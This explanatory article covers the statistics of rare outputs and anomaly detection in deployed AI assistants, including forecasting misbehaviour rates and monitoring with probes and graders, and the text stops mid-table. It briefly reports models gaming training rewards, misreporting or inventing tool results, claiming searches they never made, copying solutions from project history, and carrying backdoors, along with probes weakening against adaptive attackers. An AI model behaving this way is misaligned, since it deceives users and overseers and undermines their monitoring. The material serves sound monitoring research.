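# Rare outputs in large AI deployments: statistical outliers and anomaly detection

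## Background: rare outputs, outliers and novelty

A rare output is a kind of output that an AI system produces in roughly one in 10,000 uses or fewer. Chat assistants and similar products run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a given text. Nearly every reply is partly random, and users send inputs that testers did not anticipate. Most of the unusual outputs that result are harmless, but a few matter a great deal, such as dangerous instructions from a model that almost always refuses to give them.

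One proposal from statistics is to treat rare outputs as outliers, meaning events whose frequency an analyst can estimate and whose distance from normal behaviour they can score. The rival view is that some rare outputs are new in a way that no earlier data could have prepared anyone for. Either way, the analyst needs a unit to count, usually called a transaction. It may be one assistant turn, one tool call (a request the model sends to another program) or a whole conversation.

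### Why a model's outputs vary

A language model builds a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole completion (the text the model adds to a prompt) as the product of the steps:

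P(completion) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. If each token in a 200-token reply had a 90% chance, the probability of that exact reply is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. Nearly every long reply is this improbable in its exact wording, so rarity has to be defined another way. Dorman and colleagues choose an "observable", a quantity computed from the completion, such as how hard it is to read, and study completions for which that quantity takes unusual values. A team that monitors an assistant would more often use a behaviour type, a category defined by a written rule or an automated grader, such as "claims a search it did not make". The prevalence of a behaviour type is the share of transactions that show it.

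Operators can reduce the randomness of a model's outputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a common method called top-p sampling, which considers only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. This excludes the least likely tokens, but rare replies can still occur. For example, three permitted tokens in a row with a probability of 1% each make a one-in-a-million passage.

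Setting a model's "temperature" to zero turns off the randomness, so the software always picks the most likely token, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends partly on how many people are using the service, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum and occasionally a different token.

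### Why scale brings out rare outputs

Suppose each transaction has probability p of showing some behaviour, independently of the others. The chance that n transactions all pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour with a probability of one in a million, the formula gives:

| Transactions | Chance of at least one occurrence |
|---|---|
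| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

A one-in-a-million event has only a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million tries. The average number of occurrences is one, but some runs of a million tries contain two or three, and 37% contain none.

The top rows of the table are about where testing happens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Anthropic's summary of the paper, published under the same title, gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards. It might fail in thousands of test attempts and work after a million real ones. Safety training adds to the problem. Dorman and colleagues point out that unwanted outputs are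 often frequent in a freshly trained model, and that further training makes them improbable but not impossible. They end up in the tail, the extreme end of the distribution, where a modest test will not find them. Sampling the model repeatedly until one appears is a very inefficient way to measure them, so Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, steer sampling toward partial replies that look more likely to end in the rare event.

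One of the formula's two simplifications is that it gives every transaction the same p, when some prompts are far more likely than others to trigger a behaviour. Jones and colleagues call the probability for one fixed query its elicitation probability. They give each query its own pᵢ and write the chance of at least one occurrence as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which reduces to the simple formula when all the pᵢ are equal. An average of one in a million could come from every query carrying that small risk, or from one query in a million that triggers the behaviour every time. Counts from fresh traffic would look much the same in both cases, but resending a query that triggered the behaviour would distinguish them immediately.

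The other simplification is assuming that faults are independent, which real faults sometimes are not. During one of its 2025 incidents, Anthropic found that if a user's request went to a wrongly configured server, the next one was likely to go there too, so such faults cluster. If a one-in-a-million fault always arrives in bursts of ten, a million transactions have only about a 10% chance of containing any, though the long-run average is the same.

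If an assistant handles 10 million transactions and 10 of them show a fault, the prevalence is one in a million. A pre-release test of 10,000 transactions at the same rate would have had about a 1% chance of including at least one fault.

### Outliers, anomalies and novelties

Ten faults in 10 million are rare, but rarity alone does not make them outliers in the statistical sense. The standard definition comes from a 1980 monograph by Hawkins, which describes an outlier as an observation that "deviates so much from other observations as to arouse suspicions" that a different mechanism produced it. The deviation can be measured, but the suspicion about its cause may turn out to be wrong. Calling an output an outlier therefore leaves open whether it came from a different mechanism, such as a broken component, or was an extreme result of the same process as the other outputs.

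Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, put the measurement into symbols. Let p⁺(x) be the probability density of an observation x under normal behaviour. The anomalies are then the set

{ x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ }

where τ is a threshold low enough that normal behaviour seldom falls below it. In practice nobody knows p⁺ for an AI assistant. The analyst has to approximate it from a baseline, a set of transactions taken as normal, and from features more informative than exact wording, for the reason that the 200-token reply showed.

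Some writers distinguish between outliers, anomalies and novelties, while others use the terms interchangeably. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the difference with cats. If cats are the normal class, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty because the class itself has changed. They then drop the distinction, since the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) would reserve "novelty" for events or objects that are new and previously unknown. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar note in *Anomaly Detection* (2009) that novelties also differ in practice, because analysts typically add a novel pattern to their model of what is normal after detecting it. Hawkins's broader sense of "outlier" suits monitoring better, because when a strange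 output first arrives, nobody knows whether it is a rare case from the normal distribution or comes from a different one.

Chandola and colleagues also divide anomalies by what one has to compare them with.

A point anomaly is a single data point that is unusual compared with the data as a whole. In August 2025, Google's Gemini repeated the words "I am a disgrace" 86 times while struggling with a coding task, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic*. Such an output would probably be abnormal in any ordinary coding session. A Google product lead attributed it to an infinite looping bug. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* lists similar reports from other users going back to June.

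A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its context. That same month, some people who asked Claude a question in English may have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, where the same characters would be normal in a Thai conversation. Anthropic traced the problem to a configuration error, introduced on August 25, that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. Hawkins's suspicion would have been correct in this case, because a changed mechanism had produced the output.

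In a collective anomaly, a group of items is anomalous even though each item may look normal on its own. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that began using goblins often in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, but use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. This rise could be detected only by counting the word across many replies and comparing the count with an earlier period.

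### Two readings of a behaviour that appears late

Suppose a behaviour turns up for the first time after five million transactions. No test showed it, and no grader was looking for it.

On what could be called the tail reading, the behaviour always had a low probability, and it was first seen about when one would expect, given that the tests were small. It may still be a new type, in that it fits no category used before its discovery, but that does not mean it had no frequency until then. OpenAI researchers treated "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that was new in GPT-5.1, as a behaviour whose frequency could be measured like any other. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) put it at 35.2 per 100,000 in the real traffic of the later GPT-5.4.

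On the novelty reading, nobody could have used earlier data to give the behaviour a probability or a category, even in principle. This is called irreducible novelty, and the idea has its background in economics. In 1921 Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which one can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the harder problem that, for the most advanced AI, even the list may be unavailable. Standard decision models cannot handle this because, as *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) observes, they start from a fixed, finite set of possible states of the world, and a completely unexpected event has no place in such a set. Lo and Mueller's *WARNING* (2010), a paper on uncertainty in finance, gives the strictest version, defining irreducible uncertainty as ignorance that more data, better statistics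 and harder thinking cannot remove. Lo and Mueller suspect that such uncertainty is the exception, and Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, hold that any claim of irreducibility is relative to the information at hand.

Saying that an output has a new mechanism is a weaker claim than saying it is irreducibly novel. For example, the Thai greeting had a new cause, but engineers found it and added a test for unexpected characters.

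The two readings differ on whether the behaviour should be expected to recur. If its prevalence is one in five million and the system doesn't change, the behaviour has a 63% chance of recurring within the next five million transactions and a 95% chance within the next fifteen million. The chance of seeing no repeat in fifty million would be about 1 in 22,000, and the analyst should then give up that estimate. The tail reading could still be right, because a single sighting is weak evidence of how common one particular behaviour is. A thousand different oddities, each with a probability of one in five billion, would together produce something strange about once in five million transactions. New oddities would keep appearing, but the same one would hardly ever appear twice. The novelty reading gives no rate, so it is compatible with the behaviour never returning or returning a thousand times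 tomorrow, and waiting is therefore a poor way to test it.

The two readings differ more sharply in what they imply about forecasting. If the tail reading is right, the earlier system already had some small tendency toward the behaviour. Enough sampling on similar inputs should reveal it, and forecasts from small tests should work at least some of the time, as Jones and colleagues report for several kinds of misuse. If the novelty reading is right, a larger sample does not help, because nobody could have said beforehand what to look for. That claim is wrong about a given behaviour if someone can show, in hindsight, that the earlier data would have supported a category for it or an estimate of its probability.

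### How to measure a detector

Anomaly detection is a way to look for the 10 faults in the invented example without waiting for users to complain. Its methods measure how far an observation departs from a baseline, usually without labelled examples of failure, which are scarce almost by definition. Most detectors give more unusual outputs a higher anomaly score and flag those above a threshold the analyst picks. The Alan Turing Institute lists anomaly detection among techniques for monitoring AI systems, and warns that sensitive settings produce too many false alarms while cautious ones miss real problems.

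Suppose a detector flags 100 of the 10 million transactions, and 8 of those 100 are among the 10 real faults. Its recall, the share of true failures that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of normal outputs that it flags, is 92 out of 9,999,990, or about 9 in a million. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are true failures, is 8 out of 100, or 8%. The false positive rate looks excellent and the precision looks poor, although both reflect the same 92 mistakes, because the false positive rate is a share of all normal outputs and precision is a share of only the flagged outputs.

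These three figures change whenever the analyst moves the threshold. Researchers who want one number for all thresholds often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal output, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, about 100,000 normal outputs in 10 million transactions will, on average, score higher than a given failure.

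## Define a transaction, its baseline and the features to record

Recall, precision and prevalence are shares of a total, so an analyst has to decide what to count before measuring any of them. That choice can change a reported rate severalfold even if the system stays the same.

### The unit of analysis

Suppose the 10 million transactions in the earlier example are assistant turns of 500 tokens each, from 2 million conversations and 500,000 users. The fault is a stray foreign word, one token long, which appears once in each of ten turns. Its prevalence depends on the unit, and for the larger units also on whether the ten faults are scattered or bunched:

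| Unit | Number of units | Ten faults, ten users | Ten faults, one user, two conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 5 billion | 0.002 per million | 0.002 per million |
| Turn | 10 million | 1 per million | 1 per million |
| Conversation | 2 million | 5 per million | 1 per million |
| User | 500,000 | 20 per million | 2 per million |

Published figures show similar gaps between the share of messages and the share of users affected. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. These figures measure signs of distress in users rather than faults in the model, but the arithmetic is the same. In 2025, Anthropic sent some requests to wrongly configured servers. The fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16%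 in the worst hour, but about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its coding product, had at least one message misrouted.

Some published rates cannot be converted to another unit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a more harmful answer than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts. For one of the four, only about half of the sampled responses were bad. Users receive responses, but the share of bad responses cannot be calculated from the share of bad prompts.

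A sensible default for a transaction is the smallest unit that contains the whole fault. For a stray character, one turn is enough, and Williams and colleagues graded only the final assistant turn of each conversation. AI agents carry out tasks through long series of tool calls, sometimes hundreds. For these, *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) used the single tool call as the unit, which keeps one dubious command from getting lost among many routine ones.

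Other faults need a larger unit. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages that are each ordinary on their own. ChatGPT's safeguards can also become less reliable as a conversation grows long, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, so a per-turn rate from short chats may understate the risk in long ones. Whatever the unit, it is worth storing which conversation, user and server each transaction came from. A team can then combine turn scores into a conversation score later, though it cannot split a conversation score back into turns.

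### Building the baseline

A single baseline for all traffic makes small groups look abnormal. If Thai accounts for 0.1% of conversations and a detector flags the most unusual 0.1% of replies, every flagged reply could be an ordinary Thai one. The usual remedy is to split the baseline by product, language, task and model version and compare each output with its own group.

Recording only the model version is not enough, because faults can also come from the surrounding product or the hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the complaints came from three changes to the product around the model, while the model's weights (its learned numbers) stayed the same. The changes took effect at different times and affected different parts of the traffic. The 2025 fault behind the Thai greeting arose on one type of chip serving Anthropic's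 own interface, and it did not affect customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms.

Splitting the data, however, leaves fewer turns in each group. Four products, twenty languages, ten tasks and three model versions make 2,400 groups. Ten million turns would give each about 4,200 on average, but real traffic is uneven and many groups would have only a few dozen, far too few to tell which values occur less than once in a thousand turns. One compromise is to split only by what affects the feature being measured. For example, the alphabet of a reply depends on language, while its length depends more on the task. If a group is still too small, the analyst can use a broader one.

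Customers who rent a model from a provider may not know when the version changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap check. An auditor repeatedly sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two periods. In experiments on small open models, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two other methods tested. A detected change is a reason to start a new baseline, though it doesn't show whether the model became better or worse.

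#### Keeping faults out

If the baseline contains the fault, a detector trained on it can miss that fault. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that training data for anomaly detectors often contains unnoticed anomalies. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains how this harms one family of detectors. Training pushes the anomaly score toward zero at every point in the baseline, including the unnoticed anomalies. Across 57 datasets, the standard version of such a detector performed worse than every classical method when the training data was contaminated. An older technique that estimates the centre and spread of the data from its most tightly grouped part remained among the best. The datasets were tables of numbers, so the mechanism is more likely to apply to AI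 monitoring than the exact ranking.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports the same problem in a language model. Its detector learns from 200 clean examples and looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. One version of Llama-3 had already begun to misbehave on clean inputs, so the detector could barely distinguish them from triggered ones. It missed 77% of the attacks on that version, compared with an average of about 4% for the other Llama-3 versions tested.

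A one-in-a-million fault will hardly change a baseline's averages. It does more damage if the detector compares each new output with the most similar past example, because a single copy of the fault in the baseline can make the next one look normal. Bursts of faults distort a baseline more. If one had been recorded during the worst hour of Anthropic's misrouting incident, misrouted requests would have made up 16% of the "normal" traffic for that model.

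To clean the data, Masakuna and colleagues train a network to compress and rebuild each data point, measure how well the copies match early in training, and remove every suspect point. They don't need to know beforehand how many anomalies there are. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) instead leaves the trained detector unchanged and uses further evidence to adjust its scores. Removing suspect points may also discard legitimate but unusual replies, which then set off false alarms whenever they recur, so a reviewer should at least check what was removed.

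#### How recent, and how complete

A baseline built from a long history covers seasonal patterns, such as school terms, while one built from a short history is closer to current use. Williams and colleagues used a long window and later suspected that recent data would have been better. For the typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to OpenAI's instructions to its models may explain some of this variation. Their forecasts of misbehaviour from simulated deployments were clearly worse with much older data. Estimates based on recent ChatGPT traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for those based on public chats from 2023 and 2024.

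A baseline that rolls forward every week hides slow change. For example, the growing use of "goblin" in ChatGPT might never have stood out against the week before. Keeping a fixed reference period alongside the rolling one guards against this.

The traffic a baseline leaves out also matters. For privacy or technical reasons, the OpenAI data excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed this use of their data. A fault that occurs only when someone attaches a file could not have appeared in it.

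### Dependence between transactions

Turns from one conversation share a user, a subject and often a server, so 20 of them contain less information than 20 turns from different users. Survey statisticians had the same problem when they interviewed several people in one neighbourhood. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies the statisticians' correction to texts.

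Give each turn the value 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and let σ² be the variance of that value. Let ρ be the correlation between any two turns in the same group. The variance of the total for a group of m turns is then

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the turns were independent, it would be just mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of turns by it gives the effective sample size. For 700,000 turns in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The effective sample size is then about 241,000, and the margin of error is √2.9, or about 1.7, times wider than if the turns were independent. If turns within a group always agreed (ρ = 1), the effective sample size would be only 35,000.

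Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 answers to 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, had questions in groups of about 45, with each group built from a single rule. The correlation was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, so the test was equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions.

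The choice of group can matter more than the correlation. Suppose each server handles 10,000 of the 700,000 turns, and turns on the same server have a correlation of 0.001. The design effect is about 11, so the sample is equivalent to about 64,000 independent turns. An analyst who grouped only by conversation would miss this effect. Faults like Anthropic's misrouting, which tended to keep a user on the same faulty server, can produce it. Analysts can avoid choosing a single value of ρ by computing the margin of error directly from the observed groups, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. When there are only a few groups, Anglin's simulations support widening the interval further, because a few servers provide little information about how much servers differ.

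For rare outputs, the effective sample size is only a rough guide. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls it a first-order approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own probability of failure, drawn from a beta distribution. If a fault has a prevalence of one in a million and the same 700,000 turns are in groups of 20, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 50% if the turns were independent. Using the effective sample size of 241,000 turns gives 21%, while a beta-binomial model with the same correlation (ρ = 0.1) gives 32%. Neither correction is reliable unless ρ is estimated from the behaviour in question, and ten sightings are too few to estimate it well.

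Dependence can also help. In *Who Gets Named*, every model answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancelled out in comparisons between models. A team that replays the same prompts through an old and a new version gets the same benefit.

### What to record about each transaction

Engineers cannot always go back and read a strange reply, so they may have only the features recorded at the time. Anthropic's privacy controls, for example, limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported. In 2025 these controls kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce bugs.

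**Length, repetition and language** are the easiest features to record and the least intrusive, since the system can keep the counts and discard the text. A count of repeated phrases would have caught Gemini calling itself a disgrace 86 times, and a check for unexpected alphabets would have caught the Thai greeting. Dorman and colleagues suggest counting consecutive repeated tokens as a faster substitute for a measure of readability. But a fluent reply of normal length passes all these checks, even if it contains dangerous instructions or describes a search that never took place.

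**Log-probabilities** are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. Recording them takes little extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway, and they can expose a word that fits badly with the text around it. But they can also mislead badly. Dorman and colleagues found that a small story-writing model gave high probability to a passage that repeated "ru" more than 50 times. Log-probabilities can also fail to reveal a fault in the calculation of the probabilities themselves. The error behind the Thai greeting gave unsuitable tokens a high probability, so logs from the same server might have looked normal, and someone would have had to recompute the values on a healthy server. Outside analysts often cannot get log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access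 to many providers, returned them. They also cite research that used log-probabilities to recover users' prompts, so the logs need the same protection as the text.

**Embeddings** are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. They can reveal an unusual subject or tone that simple counts would miss. Most of the evidence comes from tasks that depend on such differences. *TAD-Bench* (2025) covers spam, fake news and offensive language, and *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) covers news, social media and scientific publications. Small but serious errors are harder to find with embeddings, because an answer that recommends 50 milligrams of a drug has nearly the same embedding as one that recommends 5. Each text must be run through an embedding model, which is usually much smaller than the assistant. Deleting the original text does not make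 the record anonymous, since an embedding is designed to preserve meaning.

**Summaries of agent actions** help embeddings group tool calls by purpose. The raw text of a call is full of file and project names, so its embedding tends to group it with other calls from the same project. Zhong and colleagues have a language model write two short lines for each call, one on what the agent did and one on the likely reason, without project-specific names. Two agents that search different programs for the same kind of function should then get nearly identical summaries. The summaries reveal unusual strategies, such as looking up the answer in a project's history, but they hide faults in the details they omit, and the stated reason is the summarising model's guess. A behaviour that occurs in only one or two runs may also not form a visible group. The method requires a model call for every action.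 The summaries contain less private information than the originals, but the summarising model still has to read the originals.

**Internal activations** are the numbers that a model computes in its layers as it processes text. They can reveal a problem before the model has written anything. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) notes that a running model already produces them, and that a probe, a small classifier trained on them, adds little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that a language model needs for the same job. Earlier probe designs failed on inputs much longer than their training examples, and even the improved ones did little against attackers who adapted to them. The detector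 of Min and colleagues needs no examples of failure, but in the backdoor tests it wrongly flagged about 12% to 16% of clean inputs. At that rate, 10 million transactions would produce over a million false alarms.

Keeping all the activations is rarely practical. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer for each token produces about 130 megabytes for a 500-token reply, at two bytes per number. Most systems would store only the probe's score. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for doing this in a live service, where one batch mixes tokens from many users and the software has to match each row of numbers to the right request. By default, its background monitors drop data when they fall behind, so gaps are most likely at busy times, which is a problem if the fault depends on server load. The software also removes prompt text by default from the reports it sends to other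 systems. Scores vary with the server's settings. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), overall accuracy hid between half and nearly nine-tenths of the changes in individual verdicts, although the ranking of examples remained stable. Stored scores should therefore include a record of the server settings.

**Grader scores** come from a language model that reads a transaction and applies a written rule. They are the most direct way to count known types of behaviour, including subtle ones such as a false claim about a search. They tend to miss behaviour that the rule's author did not foresee. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that was copying a solution from a project's history, the model called this "a routine investigation step" until they gave it a report describing the trick. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*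 (2025) shows that repeated verdicts on one item are correlated, so each extra verdict adds less information than an independent one would. With a correlation of 0.5, five verdicts provide less information than two independent ones. People may also disagree about the rule itself. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

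A grader also has to read the conversation, so graders and summaries are the most intrusive of these features. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. They used a probe to settle the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones, fewer than 10%, to the language model. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as the language model alone and made fewer errors, though the error comparison had wide margins of uncertainty. A team that does this should still send the grader a random sample of the cases that the probe settled. Otherwise, it cannot tell how many faults the probe misses, and it cannot use the failure rate among the uncertain cases to estimate prevalence in all traffic.

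## Calculate how many rare outputs to expect and what a sample can miss

Once a grader has labelled every transaction, an analyst can count how often a behaviour type occurs. The same system could have produced a higher or lower count by chance, so the analyst also needs to know how far the observed rate may be from the true rate. This matters most when the count is zero, because a system can have a surprising number of faults and still produce a count of zero.

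### From a count to a prevalence

If each of n transactions shows a behaviour with the same probability p, independently of the others, the number of occurrences K follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The last two factors give the probability of one particular arrangement of k faults among n transactions, and the fraction counts the possible arrangements. When n is large and p is small, only their product λ = np matters, and the simpler Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answer:

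P(K = k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

If one in a million transactions has a fault, the expected number of faults in 10 million transactions (λ) is 10. The chance of exactly 10 faults is only 12.5%, and the count falls between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. Suppose one batch of 10 million has 6 faults and the next has 14. If the fault rate is constant, 20 faults will split at least this unevenly between the two batches about 12% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence that the rate changed.

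Usually the analyst knows the count and wants the rate. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the rate at which a count this low or lower would have a probability of just 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have a probability of 2.5%. The Poisson formula gives these intervals for the expected number of faults:

| Faults counted | 95% interval for the expected number |
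|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Dividing these limits by the number of transactions gives the limits on prevalence. Ten faults in 10 million transactions imply a prevalence between about 0.5 and 1.8 per million, a nearly fourfold range. If the transactions are correlated, the interval is wider, and the design effect shows roughly how much.

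### What a clean test rules out

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n tests all miss a behaviour of prevalence p, to 5% and solving for p gives the highest prevalence that a clean test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. (The table has 3.7 for a count of zero because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end.) If 10,000 tests show no faults, the 95% upper limit is 3 in 10,000, or up to 3,000 faults in 10 million transactions. The assistant in the example had only 10. 10,000 clean tests cannot distinguish between these two rates, because a sample of that size would probably show no faults at the lower rate and would show none 5% of the time at the higher one. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million clean tests.

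Drug safety specialists have used the rule for decades, because a trial of a few thousand patients often misses a rare side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that applies the rule to side effects reported only after a drug is on sale. The article warns that doing so can make some of these side effects look more common than they are, for the same reason that 3,000 is so far above 10. For confidence levels other than 95%, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more general formula. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the equation above, for example, gives a 99% limit of about 4.6/n.

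A test that finds no faults also means little if the testers would have missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. If a grader has recall r, the limit becomes 3/(rn). For 10,000 clean tests, the limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3.75 in 10,000 if the grader catches 80% of faults, and to 6 in 10,000 if it catches half.

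All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. If testers wrote the 10,000 prompts themselves, the limit applies to prompts like theirs, and users may send quite different ones.

### Forecasting rates by replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues deal with this problem by testing a new model on conversations that people had with an older one, a method they call deployment simulation. They choose user messages at random from past traffic, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next turn in place of the old model's answer. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast. After the release, the same graders read real traffic from the new model, and the team compares the forecast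 with the observed rate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 behaviour types. Eleven concerned harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as harassment or reinforcing a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool call.

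#### How accurate the forecasts were

Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 pairs (20 types in each of three models). OpenAI made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect. The correlation was 0.65 when OpenAI replaced company data with public chats, the only data outside researchers have.

The correlation of 0.91 is limited evidence that the simulation forecasts rates well. It compares the logarithms of the rates, and the real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000. With such a wide range, a forecast can be wrong by a factor of three and still correctly place a type among the common or the rare ones. For the 20 GPT-5.4 types alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88. Using the old GPT-5.2 rates as the forecast, without any simulation, gives about 0.87.

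OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulations had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the old rates would have had about the same median error.

Simulation is more useful when a rate changes. GPT-5.2 misreported its use of tools in 65 of every 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. The simulation was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between these models, but for only three of the nine that changed less.

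Across all three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests use "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Both methods could make a prediction in 13 of the cases with changes that large, and the simulation was right in 12 of them, compared with seven for the challenging prompts.

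Before the release, the team had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the old rates overall. The test scored each forecast p against the K occurrences in N real turns by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Simulation had the better score for 11 of 20 types but a slightly worse average, so the hypothesis failed. The average depends heavily on a few common types. For invented facts, simulation forecast 127 per 100,000 and the real rate was 322, while the old rate of 268 was much closer. Without that one type, simulation would have had the better average. Rare types hardly affect the score, even when the forecast is far off. Extremist content occurred at 4.6 per 100,000, about 3.5 times the forecast of 1.3, but barely changed the total. The test therefore provides little evidence of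 how well simulation forecasts the rarest behaviour.

#### The amendments to the preregistration

The published forecasts differ somewhat from the ones the team registered on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team therefore made the published forecasts without knowing the outcome, but did not make all of them before the release.

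Two corrections followed after the team had seen the results. One fixed an error in the estimates from challenging prompts, which made that competing method stronger. The other concerned the old rate for invented facts, which someone had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake had made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable to simulation if neither method were really better:

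| Version | Simulation against old rates | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
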